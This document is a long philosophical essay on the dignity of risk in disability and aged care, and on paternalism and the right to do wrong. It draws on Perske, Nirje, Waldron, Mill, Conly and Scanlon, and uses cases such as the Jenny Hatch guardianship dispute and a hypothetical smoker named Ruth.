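# The dignity of risk and the right to make one's own mistakes

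## What the dignity of risk is and where it came from

The dignity of risk is the principle that letting people take reasonable risks is part of treating them as full human beings. It grew out of services for people with intellectual disabilities. Robert Perske, an American advocate, gave it its name and published a short article about it in 1972. Carers and clinicians now also apply it to people with mental illness and older people, usually where it conflicts with the duty of care, the legal or professional obligation to take reasonable steps to keep someone from harm.

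A guardianship case from Virginia shows how protection can restrict a person's life. Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome, worked part time and volunteered for political campaigns, according to the American Civil Liberties Union. In August 2012 a petition was filed to put her under full guardianship, so that someone else would decide where she lived and what medical treatment she had. The court imposed a temporary guardianship during the case, and Hatch went to live in a group home. According to the National Resource Center for Supported Decision-Making, the people in charge there took away her mobile phone and laptop and would not let her see her friends.

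A year later, after six days of trial, Judge David Pugh let her go back to two of those friends, Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert. They had hired her at their thrift shop and, as ABA Journal's *Woman with Down syndrome wins court case* reports, had taken her into their home after a bicycle accident, so living independently had real dangers for her. According to Disability Scoop's *Woman With Down Syndrome Prevails In Guardianship Dispute*, the judge still found that she needed a guardian, but held that he had to take her wishes into account, and he made Morris and Talbert her temporary guardians.

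### The tour of Sweden and Denmark

In the 1960s Perske was chaplain at the Kansas Neurological Institute, where he made friends with the residents and began to wonder why they lived there, as his friend Quincy Abbot recalled in *A Celebration of Life Delivered at Robert Perske's Memorial Service*. Institutions of the period were not reliably safe. The Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities' *In Honor of Robert Perske* quotes him as saying that more than 10 percent of the people at one institution where he had worked were dying of problems related to nutrition. He then went to Scandinavia on a travel award from the National Association for Retarded Children.

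Denmark passed a new law on services for people with intellectual disabilities in 1959, and Sweden followed in 1968. Both laws drew on an idea that reformers called normalisation. Bengt Nirje, who directed the Swedish parents' association, defined it in *The Normalization Principle And Its Human Management Implications* (1969) as making available patterns of everyday life as close as possible to those of mainstream society. He meant this literally: a bedtime no earlier than that of one's younger siblings, a workplace in a different building from one's home, and a holiday once a year. Risk is not part of the definition but follows from it, because an ordinary life includes getting lost and getting hurt.

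Nirje put this consequence into practice in youth clubs, the first of which he started in 1965. By the time of Perske's visit there were 21, each with about twenty members, some of them college students and others young people with intellectual disabilities. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972) describes how they worked. To become a full member, a disabled person had to learn to travel alone from home to the clubroom in central Stockholm. The club might then hold an evening in a district the members had never seen and leave them to find their way back, asking strangers for directions and working out which bus to take. On a day at an amusement park, the leaders might arrange to be "called away". The students had to let the disabled members make their own decisions, even mistaken ones. The Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities' *We are people first*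 quotes Nirje's reason: "To be allowed to be human means to be allowed to fail."

The club members went on to hold national meetings, with twenty people at the first in 1968 and more in 1970. In *Bengt Nirje on Normalization* (1993), a recording the council made, Nirje recalled that the meetings alarmed some people, who told him "They can't think" and wanted the meetings stopped.

Perske found the same attitude to risk in Scandinavian factories. In the Örebro district of Sweden, he watched a 19-year-old man with Down syndrome work a punch press ten or twelve feet high, which would have crushed any hand left under it. He saw such machines in several other towns, where disabled workers made parts for cars and furniture, and he judged the danger normal for industry in those countries. His rule was that nobody should redesign a job merely because a disabled person will do it, if that person can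 do it as safely as anyone else on the same equipment. In one workshop, fifteen deaf young men and adolescents with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. Their foreman pointed out that a hearing worker can hear when a machine is about to break, so he taught them to watch for signs of this instead. The lathes were more dangerous to workers who could not hear them, so equal access required extra training.

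Many institutions kept men and women apart, sometimes for life. At the Örebro workshop Perske met Bö, who was about 26, and Marie, who was 21. Both had spasticity. They worked on the same assembly line, looked forward to meeting at lunch, and were planning, with professional help, to live together. They risked heartbreak, and the staff treated this as a risk the couple could take.

His remaining examples were about buildings. Some local governments required an outside fire escape, special exits and expensive detectors before a small group of disabled people could live in a two-storey house, but required none of this when a staff member moved a family of the same size into the same house. Swedish designers gave disabled residents glass walls, hanging lamps and even spiral staircases. Perske admitted that a person who walked on the wrong side of these staircases could be "maimed or killed".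 This is the weakest part of the article, because people learn little from a dangerous staircase, and a resident who needs help to leave a burning house is in more danger than a family who can run out. Perske's point about expectations was better. No residents swung from the lamps, and he thought this was because nobody expected them to.

### Three claims about overprotection

The word for intellectual disability in Perske's title was then the standard clinical and legal term, and it was also the name of the journal that published him. Rosa's Law, passed in 2010, replaced it in American federal usage, and Garland-Thomson (2022), in *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*, writes that a bioethicist now winces at it. Perske's argument does not depend on the term. He combined three claims in his abstract that need different kinds of support.

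One argument is that overprotection injures dignity. Barring an adult from ordinary risks because of a diagnosis treats them as less than an adult, which is insulting even if they would have gained nothing from taking the risk. Perske was inconsistent about what is harmed. In his abstract he wrote of people's sense of their own dignity, a feeling that researchers could ask them about. Elsewhere he wrote of dignity itself, a standing that someone brought up under constant supervision might lose without feeling the loss. Garland-Thomson, a disability scholar born with unusually formed hands and arms, has described the feelings involved from her own experience. Going out into a world that did not expect her hurt her self-esteem over decades, but she still thinks the benefits outweighed the harm.

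Perske also claimed that overprotection stunts development. People learn to judge risks by taking some, so a young man who never crosses Stockholm alone never learns how, and his helplessness then looks like a good reason for keeping him at home. This explanation is plausible and fits the clubs, but the article offers only a sympathetic visitor's observations. It contains no injury figures, no comparison with people who stayed under supervision and no follow-up of the club members, so readers cannot tell how much the members learned or how much harm they came to while learning.

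The last claim is that removing all risk from someone's life lowers that person in other people's eyes. Perske told of a ten-year-old boy, Billy, who wandered away from an institution and got lost in the woods in freezing weather. The institution called back its off-duty staff to search. Two teenage residents, Ray and Elmer, asked to help, waited while a staff member sought approval from superiors, and then found him. The staff realized only afterwards that they had 75 other teenagers who might have joined the search sooner. One rescue proves little about attitudes in general, but it does show how low opinions of people can persist, since nobody sees courage in those who never get a chance to show it. Protecting Ray and Elmer also put Billy in danger, because he spent longer in the cold while they waited for permission.

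### "Fair and prudent"

Perske argued that disabled people should have a "fair and prudent" share of risk, "commensurate with their functioning", and he granted that the impulse to protect them can be benevolent and helpful at the right time. The schemes he admired gave people independence in stages. At Vingåker, boarding-school pupils lived on their own for a weekend and then returned to the school to discuss how it had gone. At Flen, people leaving an institution trained in a supervised hostel before they moved into flats.

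"Fair" concerns how a person's share of risk compares with everyone else's, while "prudent" concerns whether that person can handle a particular hazard. A spiral staircase might be a fair risk for someone but not a prudent one. Neither word specifies who judges, and in the article it is nearly always the professionals, who are to "help find the proper amount of normal risk" for each person. In Nirje's clubs, too, the leaders arranged much of the risk for the members.

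Later slogans tend to leave out the limits. Outdoors Queensland's *What is the Dignity of Risk?* (2015) defines the idea as a right to take risks and a right to fail in taking them, without mentioning any limits. Some of this is abbreviation, but some reflects that disabled people were now speaking for themselves. People First began with a conference of self-advocates in Oregon in 1974, which nearly 600 people attended. In the independent living movement, Nosek, Narita and colleagues' *A Philosophical Foundation for the Independent Living & Disability Rights Movements* (1982) called on disabled people to take complete responsibility for their own lives. People who want that responsibility have little use for somebody else deciding how much risk they may take. James Meadours, who tells his story in Meadours and Gaventa's *Dignity of Risk*, was watching the 1992 Super Bowl with friends from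 church when he decided, without any programme scheduling it, to leave his group home for a place of his own.

### Mental health and aged care

In mental health, people often argued for the dignity of risk without using the phrase. Patricia Deegan, a psychologist who was diagnosed with schizophrenia as a teenager, argued that people recovering from mental illness must be willing to "try and fail, and try again". In *Recovery*, she wrote that many rehabilitation programmes punished failure. Participants who failed at one stage had to start again from the beginning, and those who missed too many days at a work placement could lose their place in the whole programme. She wanted programmes to let people return at any time and pick up where they had left off, so that they could still fail but would lose less when they did. She also warned against pressing independence on everyone, because for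 some people who relapse often, "independent living" means loneliness in a rented room. Open Forum's *Dignity of Risk*, which does use the phrase, identifies a more mundane obstacle: deciding for patients takes staff less time than planning with them.

In aged care the typical risks are smaller and arise daily. The Independence Center, a disability organisation, published the recollections of a long-term care ombudsman, an official who looks into residents' complaints. One of her first cases, in 2005, came from a diabetic man whose care home refused him dessert, citing a physician's order and the family's request. He answered that he had fought in the South Pacific in the Second World War and had earned his chocolate cake. *Dignity of risk* (2011), a post on a health care ethics blog, asks how much danger of a fall is acceptable for a frail woman who lives alone and loves her apartment. Perske's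 claim about development applies little to either case, since neither person needs to practise for a later life. His claim about dignity still applies, as does a point he hardly mentioned, that the cake and the apartment are good in themselves.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

The care home's treatment of the veteran was paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Soft paternalism means interfering only when the choice may be uninformed, coerced, based on deception or otherwise not the person's own. Hard paternalism means interfering with an informed and voluntary choice because it is judged to be bad for the person making it.

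John Stuart Mill gave the standard illustration of the difference between soft and hard paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. This is soft paternalism, because it serves an aim he already has and makes up for a fact he doesn't know. If he learns that the planks are rotten and still wants to cross, perhaps because somebody he loves is on the other side, continuing to hold him would be hard paternalism. Mill held that when harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason is good enough, and others may warn him but may not stop him. Mill made exceptions for children,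 for the delirious and for people too excited or absorbed to reflect.

He also made a broader exception. His doctrine covered only people "in the maturity of their faculties", and he thought those who still needed others to take care of them must be protected against their own actions. For more than a century, institutions treated all people with intellectual disabilities as belonging to that group. The disability movement therefore often objects less to the principle of soft paternalism than to the premise that a person cannot make the decision. The people who told Nirje that his club members could not think were giving a soft paternalist's reason, as was anyone who held that Hatch could not decide where to live. If they had been right, stepping in might have been justified, but they inferred incapacity from a diagnosis, whereas the law of decision-making capacity looks at the particular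 decision. If the veteran understood what sugar does to a diabetic, however, only hard paternalism could justify taking away his cake.

The definition also applies to some of the movement's supporters. A club leader who slips away from an amusement park so that the members will learn to cope has, without asking them, overridden whatever they wanted for their own good.

### Imprudent choices and wrong choices

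All these cases concern imprudent choices, which are bad for the chooser, whether or not they are morally wrong. A morally wrong choice breaches a duty, usually to somebody else. A choice can have either fault without the other. A man who spends his savings on a motorcycle he can barely control is imprudent. If he had promised the money to his daughter for her studies, he also wrongs her, and he would wrong her just as much if he put it into a sensible pension instead.

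Disability advocates have mostly defended imprudent choices, and their reasons do not easily apply to morally wrong ones. The father may well learn something from breaking his promise, but his daughter suffers for it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took up this harder case in 1981, asking whether a person can have a right to do something morally wrong.

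## Whether a person can have a right to do wrong

People say "that is wrong, but you have a right to do it", which sounds odd. If rights mark out what someone may do, nobody should have a right to do what they may not. Waldron defended the remark in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), using mostly ordinary cases: a lottery winner gives nothing to charity, someone works for an organisation with racist leanings, a campaign worker manipulates simple-minded voters, an athlete enters a racially segregated competition, and a man is rude in a railway carriage. Wright (2009) observes in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* that in each case the person seems to be acting wrongly and also seems to have a right to do so without interference.

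Abraham Lincoln thought there could be no right to do wrong. In his 1858 debates with Stephen Douglas, he argued that anyone who admits slavery is wrong cannot logically say that people have a right to practise it. European languages encourage this view. Kubota, in *不正を働く権利* ("A Right to Do Wrong"), points out that English, German and French each use one word for the noun and the adjective (right, Recht, droit), and that this is not a coincidence, as it is with "light" for a lamp and "light" for a feather. But the puzzle doesn't come only from the shared word, since Kubota finds the phrase uncomfortable in Japanese too, because the basic function of a right is to secure conduct that people approve of. The puzzle also predates Waldron. Mautner (1993) found the solution clearly stated by Francis Hutcheson, who became a professor in Glasgow in 1730 and explained how someone can have a right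 to do what morality forbids.

### Liberties and claim-rights

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld separated several things that lawyers were all calling "rights", including liberties and claim-rights. A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it. If two passengers see the last free seat on a bus, both are at liberty to take it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. A claim-right puts a duty on other people. Once one passenger has sat down, the other has a duty not to drag her out of the seat.

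Since a wrong act breaches a duty, nobody can have a liberty to do wrong. A claim-right, however, concerns what other people must do. A lottery winner can have a duty to give away some of his winnings even though everyone else has a duty not to take them. Brownlee (2019), in *Getting Rights out of Wrongs*, writes that people have claim-rights against interference when they say mean things, are wasteful or join xenophobic groups, but no moral permission to do so.

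The phrase "a right to do wrong" can still mislead, because it sounds like a separate right, on a par with free speech. Wright shows that a general right to do wrong would defeat itself, because violating it would be wrong, and so the right would protect its own violation. Waldron needs only the more modest idea that familiar rights such as free speech and property cover some wrong acts along with many good and morally neutral ones.

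Some philosophers tried to explain the cases away by arguing that either the right or the wrong was provisional and would disappear on further thought. Waldron answered that the cases seem to contain real rights and real wrongs. Others supposed that a right to do something makes doing it reasonable. Muñoz gives a counterexample in *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Mark Osiel. A person who is told she should get a flu shot might reply that she has a right to decide what happens to her body. She may well have that right, but her reply doesn't address whether refusing is wise or decent.

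### Waldron's argument

Hohfeld's distinction proves less than Waldron wanted. According to *Rights to Do Wrong*, Pomona College's class notes on his paper, the distinction shows how a right to do wrong is possible. Waldron also made a stronger claim, according to the college's outline of the same paper, that given the nature of rights there must be such a right.

1. A right protects a range of choices. People defend a particular act by showing that it falls within the range.
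2. A range deserves protection when choosing within it matters to self-definition, meaning a person's deciding for herself what sort of person to be and what life to lead.
3. Every act is morally required, prohibited or indifferent, and when one option is required, the alternatives to it are prohibited.
4. Suppose that rights never covered prohibited acts. Where morality requires something, only the required act would remain, which is no choice at all. Elsewhere only indifferent acts would remain, and choices among those are trivial.
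5. People do not define themselves through trivial choices, so a range cut down in this way would lose the justification given in step 2.
6. Rights that serve self-definition must therefore cover some wrong acts.

Muñoz sums up the thought behind steps 4 and 5 by saying that rights would do little for anyone's autonomy if they protected only choices like the one between chocolate and vanilla ice cream.

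Step 1 is accurate as a description. A woman whose neighbours ask what entitles her to join a racist group will cite freedom of association, and she need not first show that joining is good for her. But Wright asks why anyone should reason so indirectly. If rights exist to serve autonomy, his term for the self-definition in step 2, a neighbour could ask directly whether joining the group will help her to direct her own life. It probably won't, and in that case the neighbour seems free to stop her. Step 1 needs an answer to Wright's question, but he finds no explicit one in Waldron.

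Step 2 is plausible as long as "matters" does not just mean "offers many options". Wright observes that choosing among thousands of bland political remarks does less for a person's autonomy than a single choice about whether to criticise those in power. This is a reason to protect important choices, but the remaining steps still have to show that a choice becomes important by including something wrong.

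Step 3 is the weakest. People have some moral reason to do many things that they are not required to do, such as being polite to strangers, and Waldron's three categories leave these out. Wright also finds the categories lopsided, because Waldron treats any act that morality calls for as required, but treats an act as prohibited if it is merely open to moral criticism. Strangely, this implies that deciding whether to be rude would help to define a person, but deciding whether to be generous would not, because generosity would be compulsory.

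Step 4 also fails once optional good deeds are included again. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, argues that the acts open to a person can differ morally even when all of them are permissible. A lottery winner who has done his duty can still give away a little more or nearly everything, and his decision will reveal and shape his character. Bolinger adds that morally indifferent options can differ enough in other ways to matter a great deal. Wright's example of a person who becomes a philosopher instead of entering the family business fits this point, since neither career is wrong but the choice between them is not trivial.

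### Moral character and the option of doing wrong

Waldron's defenders can answer that choosing a career determines much about a person's life, but not whether that person is honest or kind. Herstein (2012), in *Defending the right to do wrong*, holds that people can form their own moral characters only if they have some protected choice to do wrong. Callaghan's *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights* (2022) similarly says that bravery, truthfulness and fidelity seem admirable only in someone who had the opportunity to act otherwise.

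That thought supports a right to do wrong less than it first appears to, because it requires only that wrong options be available, and an option can be available without anyone having a right to it. Wright points out that a person who could easily steal and doesn't still deserves some credit, although nobody has a right to steal. A defender might rightly reply that she earns no credit if only fear of the police stops her, but most people would accept a little less moral credit in return for safer property.

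The reply has more force when people value an act mostly for its motive. A donation made at gunpoint feeds the hungry, but it is not generous. An apology made under threat is worth almost nothing. So the argument from character gives good grounds for leaving people free to be ungenerous, ungrateful or disloyal to a friend, but weak grounds for leaving them free to do things that are wrong mainly because of what they do to a victim.

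This conclusion is more limited than Waldron's, and some of his allies also defended weaker claims than he did. Enoch (2002), in *A right to violate one's duty*, maintained that taking moral rights seriously requires accepting that they sometimes protect wrong acts. His title puts the claim in its most demanding form, since violating a duty is worse than being unpleasant. Gomez (2024), in *The Defeasibility of Rights*, objects to Enoch by treating rights as defaults, general rules that settle a case unless a stronger consideration defeats them. On this view, a man can have a right to offend a stranger although, all things considered, he should not, and other people may even be justified in stopping him. Gomez concludes that such cases make sense without a special right to do wrong.

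Enoch's side can accept most of this. Even if rights are defaults, in some cases nothing will defeat the right and the act will still be wrong, and the dispute is about those cases. Gomez does show, however, that having the right need not end the discussion. Herstein similarly concedes that although no objection makes the concept incoherent, some show that the reasons of autonomy behind it are weaker, or apply less often, than its defenders had supposed. Gerhard Øverland, who defended a limited right to do wrong in 2007, also allowed that critics had weakened Waldron's thesis. Even a right with many exceptions can matter, since it can still protect the lottery winner, and it has the advantage of not resting on step 3.

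### Caution as an explanation

If rights don't have to cover wrong acts, the intuition that they do needs another explanation. Bolinger traces it to caution. Wrongly interfering and wrongly holding back are both mistakes, but they carry unequal risks, and people who sense the difference adopt a principle of restraint. Suppose wrongly stopping somebody is nine times as bad as wrongly letting them go ahead. A bystander should then hold back unless he is more than 90 percent sure that he ought to stop the act. If he were 80 percent sure, he would think the act probably wrong and still leave it alone, and he might well express this by saying that the person has a right to do it.

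Wright uses the same fallibility to defend the right. An observer who wants to promote another person's autonomy by stopping her has to work out what he would do in her position, and then whether that would be best for her, given who she is. He must also estimate how being stopped would affect him, and then how it would affect her. An error at any step spoils the result. The woman who marches with a racist organisation might see frightened children along the route and have second thoughts, or she might go home more convinced than before. A lottery winner made to give to charity might discover compassion, or he might resent it for years.

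Observers are also biased. Wright thinks that people who interfere for someone's "own good" are usually rationalising their dislike of what that person does. General rights should therefore serve autonomy better than case-by-case judgments, much as some utilitarians think that following good rules produces more happiness than working out the consequences each time. This supplies the reason that step 1 lacked, but it is a practical reason that weakens as the observer's knowledge improves.

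The hard case for both accounts is a lottery winner who sincerely agrees that he ought to give, but refuses. A bystander who takes his money and gives it to a famine charity is unlikely to be mistaken that keeping it is wrong. Yet anyone who shared Waldron's intuition at the start will probably still object. Bolinger could reply that people who feel certain are often wrong, so a habit of restraint is useful only if people keep to it even when they feel sure. That is a fair reply about bystanders in general, but it doesn't explain why the winner himself would seem to have a complaint against this bystander, who made no mistake.

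Wright largely concedes the case, because on both of his defences a person has a right to do wrong only while she does not know that she is doing wrong. His second defence starts from the liberal principle that any restriction on a person's freedom must be justifiable to that person. He infers that "it's wrong" can justify stopping her only if she knows that it is. But he also says that she may fail to know because she does not care whether the act is wrong. So a winner with a troubled conscience loses the protection that a winner who has never thought about the poor keeps. Wright's theory probably puts the protection in the wrong place, because it rewards moral indifference.

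Callaghan locates the uncertainty in the moral question itself, not in the individual observer. He replaces Waldron's three categories of acts with two, according to whether people can reasonably disagree about an act's morality, and he holds that rights protect only acts open to such disagreement. On his view, people do not normally need a right to do what is unquestionably permissible and cannot have a right to do what is unquestionably impermissible. The lottery winner passes this test, whatever he privately believes, because reasonable people disagree about how much the rich must give away.

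The test is less convincing for petty cruelty. An uncle who tells a shy child at a wedding that her singing is dreadful has done something nobody could reasonably defend, yet the other guests may not gag him. Callaghan could reply that they may not gag him because using force that way is ugly, not because he has a right to be cruel. The test also has trouble with acts that are clearly permissible. When Jenny Hatch's group home took away her phone, it stopped her from doing such things, and she badly needed a right to do them. Callaghan's "normally" allows for her case as an exception, but for people under guardianship that exception can cover most of daily life.

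### Wrongs that violate other people's rights

William Galston, replying to Waldron in 1983, pointed out that the thesis can apply only to wrongs that do not violate anyone else's rights. It therefore does not cover Lincoln's example, because a slaveholder violates the claim-rights of the people he enslaves and so has no claim to be left alone. Lincoln was right about slavery, but his general principle was too broad. The thesis also does not cover the father with the motorcycle, because his promise gave his daughter a claim to the money.

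Most of Waldron's cases satisfy Galston's restriction. The lottery winner owes no particular charity his money, and the other passengers in the railway carriage have no right to good manners. The campaign worker is harder to classify, because voters may well have a claim against people who deceive them.

In *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, Wellman (2021) poses a sharper challenge. He grants that people have a claim against interference with acts that are permissible but reflect poorly on them, which he calls "suberogatory," following the philosopher Julia Driver. He denies that they have such a claim when their acts violate the rights of others. If every case were of one kind or the other, there would be no right to do wrong. The lottery winner, for example, would be acting stingily but permissibly, so a right to act that way would not be a right to do wrong.

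The best answer is that some acts breach a duty that others may not enforce. The uncle at the wedding had a duty not to say what he said, so his remark was worse than suberogatory, but it is hard to name a right of the child's that would entitle anyone to silence him by force. Duties of charity may work the same way. A rich man can have a duty to help some of the many people in need although none of them has a claim to his money. These cases fit Herstein's definition of the right to do wrong as a right that others not enforce one's own duties. Readers who doubt that such duties exist have reason to side with Wellman.

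Not every violation of a right justifies force. If a man promises to help a friend move house and then stays in bed, he violates the friend's claim, but the friend may not drag him out of bed. The friend can complain or ask him to pay for a van. Whether an act violates somebody's rights is therefore a good first guide to whether others may prevent it, but the seriousness of the violation and the burden of preventing it also matter.

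Wellman was responding to the political philosopher Anna Stilz, who had argued that legitimate states have a right to do wrong. He replied that an individual's right to be stingy or rude cannot show that a state may commit injustices. He added that even if a people's interest in governing itself did protect a state that wronged its own citizens, it would not protect one that wronged outsiders. The same reasoning applies to smaller institutions. A care home has some discretion over how it runs its affairs, but it cannot appeal to a right to do wrong when it wrongs its residents.

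### What the right asks of other people

The right bars force, including threats and confiscation. A student in the Pomona College notes objected that this was too little to count as a right to do wrong. A man who is saying racist things has a right not to be bludgeoned, she argued, but other people may drown him out, so he has no right to say racist things. She was correct that the right consists only of particular duties of other people, and that somebody has to specify them. But the speaker has more than the ordinary protection against bludgeoning. Bystanders may seize a pickpocket by the wrist and hold him until the police come, but the speaker's right forbids them to do that to him.

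There are further reasons to limit how far the law enforces morality. As Muñoz reports, Osiel attributes the widest gaps between law and common morality partly to distrust of officials as moral enforcers, the costs of heavy policing, and the futility of forcing people to act from noble motives. Wall (2023) concludes in *Rights to Do Wrongs* that people's rights to do wrong limit the measures the law may use to improve what he calls the ethical environment of a society.

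A right to do wrong does not protect anyone from criticism. Because the act is wrong, other people may say so, and the wrongdoer cannot answer them by citing his right. Muñoz uses an example from Osiel, the dispute over a Muslim cultural centre planned near the site of the World Trade Center. Many critics called the plan insensitive to the families of those killed there, and its defenders often answered that the organisers had a right to build, which was not the point at issue. Osiel thinks Michael Bloomberg gave a better defence by offering a reason to build, namely that the centre would be a beacon of openness.

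Osiel thinks that disapproval can partly replace legal restrictions. American law lets people escape their debts through bankruptcy, and the shame attached to it discourages those who could pay but would prefer not to. Courts could instead look into every applicant's choices and assets, but that would be more intrusive. But the shame also falls on people ruined by illness or a recession, some of whom are shunned at church. Such pressure is still not force, though the difference may seem unimportant to someone whose whole social life is the church.

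How much a right to do wrong forbids others to do depends on what counts as interference. In 2023, Farbod Akhlaghi proposed that people have a right to make choices that change who they are, and to discover by making them how their lives will go. Others have a matching duty not to interfere. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, a reply to him, stresses how much he counts as interference. If the term covered honest persuasion, a woman who argued against her brother's plan to emigrate would need a special justification for speaking. This seems too strict, at least for wrong choices. An honest argument appeals to the listener's judgment and leaves the decision to him, whereas a lie bypasses his judgment and a threat overpowers it.

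A right to do wrong does not oblige others to help. A printer who declines to print leaflets for a racist party has not interfered with the party's campaign, because its members can go to another printer or buy a machine. The distinction between refusing to help and preventing also matters when an AI assistant turns down a request. A duty to help must come from something else, such as a promise, a job or an emergency.

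A claim-right against interference can be of little use by itself to someone who depends on others. A man who cannot use his hands may want to send his sister a spiteful letter. If his carer refuses to write it down, she has used no force, but she has stopped him as completely as if she had torn it up. He also needs a claim to assistance. He has one because helping him to communicate is her job, but it may have narrower limits than his claim against interference. She might reasonably refuse to write down threats, for example. If he dictates the letter to a visitor instead, the carer may tell him that it is a rotten thing to send, but she may not take it out of the post.

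## Why choices that hurt only the chooser may deserve protection

If people can have a right to act wrongly, it may seem obvious that they have a right to act foolishly. Galston's restriction, which withholds protection from wrongs that violate other people's rights, does not apply to purely imprudent choices, since they have no other victim. Lincoln's worry does not apply either, because a woman who harms only herself normally breaches no duty. She is therefore already at liberty to do it, and the remaining question is whether other people have a duty to let her. Caution is also a reason to let her choose, because outsiders can usually recognise cruelty more easily than they can tell what would make a stranger's life go well.

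Part of the earlier defence, however, does not carry over to choices that hurt only the chooser. Force ruins a gift or an apology because people value these acts mostly for their motives, but a smoker's lungs benefit from her stopping whether or not she wanted to. A paternalist can also tell the person he stops that she is the one who gains, which nobody could tell the lottery winner whose money went to charity. Anyone who defends a right to make imprudent choices has to explain what complaint the chooser has against somebody who leaves her better off.

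The distinction between imprudence and wrongdoing is also less clear if people have duties to themselves. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, argues that everyone has a moral duty to make something worthwhile of their life, for themselves or for others. Even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, would breach it by throwing his life away for a frivolous reason. Arneson admits that the duty is vague, and he would consider coercion only when someone falls far short of it. Even if he is right, showing that other people may enforce the duty takes a further argument, just as the uncle's duty not to mock the child's singing did not entitle the other guests to gag him.

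The arguments are easier to compare using a single case. Ruth, a retired bookkeeper of 60, has smoked since she was 20. She understands the risks, and her doctor has told her that quitting now would probably add about three years to her life, but she refuses. She lives alone and smokes on her balcony, so nobody else breathes the smoke. She and her late husband used to smoke there together every evening. We will assume that her addiction does not make the decision any less her own, although for many smokers it might. Her son wants to throw her cigarettes away, and some philosophers want the government to ban cigarettes.

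Some arguments on Ruth's side are about results. Arneson (1998) writes in *Paternalism* that a policy of permitting paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run. Other arguments appeal to a right of autonomy that paternalism violates even when it works. The difference matters most when the paternalist does know better.

### Knowing one's own good

Mill's argument from self-knowledge is mainly about results.

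1. Interfering with Ruth for her own good makes sense only if it makes her life better.
2. Ruth cares more about her own life than other people do, and she knows her own feelings and circumstances better.
3. People who overrule her will therefore tend to misjudge what is good for her.
4. So other people do better, on the whole, to leave the choice to her.

The first half of step 2 is Mill's claim that the individual "is the person most interested in his own well-being", which Convivium's *You'll Thank Me Later* quotes. This is usually true, but caring about an outcome does not make anyone good at predicting it. For example, people can care a great deal about their savings and still make bad investments.

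Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, presses this weakness further than most. She begins with a man about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm even if he had heard her warning and refused to believe it, and nearly everyone would agree with her. She then compares him with motorcyclists who ride without helmets. They know this is dangerous, but they may not vividly imagine life after a serious injury, so they only "sort of know" the risk. Conly thinks most people spend most of their lives in this condition, and that no sharp line separates it from ignorance. She concludes that we can settle when the state should step in only by weighing costs and benefits.

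Conly thinks the benefits of a ban are greater for cigarettes. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults still smoked despite education and high prices, and she thought it likely that most of them wished they didn't. Mill assumed that unhappy people who are free to change will do so. Conly replies that they often carry on out of inertia, and that lawmakers who don't feel the temptation at that moment can see the mistake more clearly.

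Her figures describe smokers in general, and Ruth may not be typical. One critic, who wrote about Conly for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, smoked for 35 years, enjoyed every cigarette and stopped only because of illness. The critic accuses Conly of ignoring many of the drawbacks of a ban, and lost enjoyment is plainly one of them. Conly could answer that a law has to suit most people, but this would not show that Ruth is making a mistake.

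Conly also needs a way to tell an error from an unusual preference. She says she wants to help people reach their own goals, not to impose new ones. *Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* (2014) argues that her view still veers towards perfectionism, meaning that it promotes a particular ideal of how to live. Ruth might say she would rather have her evenings on the balcony than three more years in her eighties. If Conly treats every such preference as an error of reasoning, she has assumed that a longer life is better for Ruth, which is what Ruth disputes.

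Mill's appeal to self-knowledge is strong when a decision depends on what Ruth enjoys but weak when it depends on forecasting an illness. She is the best judge of how much she enjoys those evenings, but her doctor knows more about the odds. She also can't know from her tastes or memories what severe emphysema would be like, because she has never had it.

### Learning from mistakes

Another argument for restraint applies even if Ruth is choosing badly. It extends Perske's claim about development to everyone: people who are left to make some mistakes now are likely to choose better later. Mill feared that paternalistic laws would make a whole society uniform and listless.

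Conly replies to Mill that people tend to conform even when no law makes them, and may need help to resist conforming. She also agrees with Aristotle that people become better at deciding by making good decisions, even under guidance. This is true of an apprentice who makes each decision with a teacher beside her, but a ban removes the decision and therefore the practice.

Conly's point about inertia is a stronger objection, since people who do not notice that a habit is making them worse off will not learn from it. Smoking is especially hard to learn from because the harm appears decades after the first cigarette, and a smoker may discover it through a fatal diagnosis.

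Suppose Ruth will learn nothing from smoking, and will blame the damp in her flat if she falls ill. The argument from learning then gives no reason to let her smoke. Yet few people who thought her son should leave her cigarettes alone would change their minds. Nor would they think her claim had steadily weakened since she was 20 because she had less time left to use what she learned. Learning is a good reason to let young people, and people new to independence, make mistakes they can recover from, but it cannot be the main reason to protect the choices of older adults.

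### What a choice is worth to the person who makes it

People can also value a choice for reasons other than what it teaches them. *The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon, 1986) describes three kinds of value a choice can have. Ordering for oneself in a restaurant has instrumental value because it is usually a good way to get food one likes. A choice has demonstrative value, which Scanlon later called representative value, when it expresses something about the chooser. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would pick one she liked better, because his choice will show his feelings and how well he knows her. A choice has symbolic value when having it shows something about a person's standing. Where adults normally order their own meals, a man might rather order badly than let his sophisticated friends order for him and so admit that he doesn't understand the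 menu.

Scanlon uses his general theory of morality to turn these values into a moral claim. In that theory, people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reasonably reject a rule that takes away a valuable choice when others could easily have left it to them. The strength of Ruth's claim therefore depends on how valuable this choice is.

Scanlon also sets out when a law that restricts people for their own good is likely to seem justified. The choice must threaten a very serious loss, and the circumstances must make people's own choices a poor way of avoiding it. The law must take away little of the choice's demonstrative value. The tendency to choose badly must also be so common that the law does not treat any particular group as inferior. Scanlon thinks seat-belt laws take almost nothing away from people, though he acknowledges that some drivers disagree.

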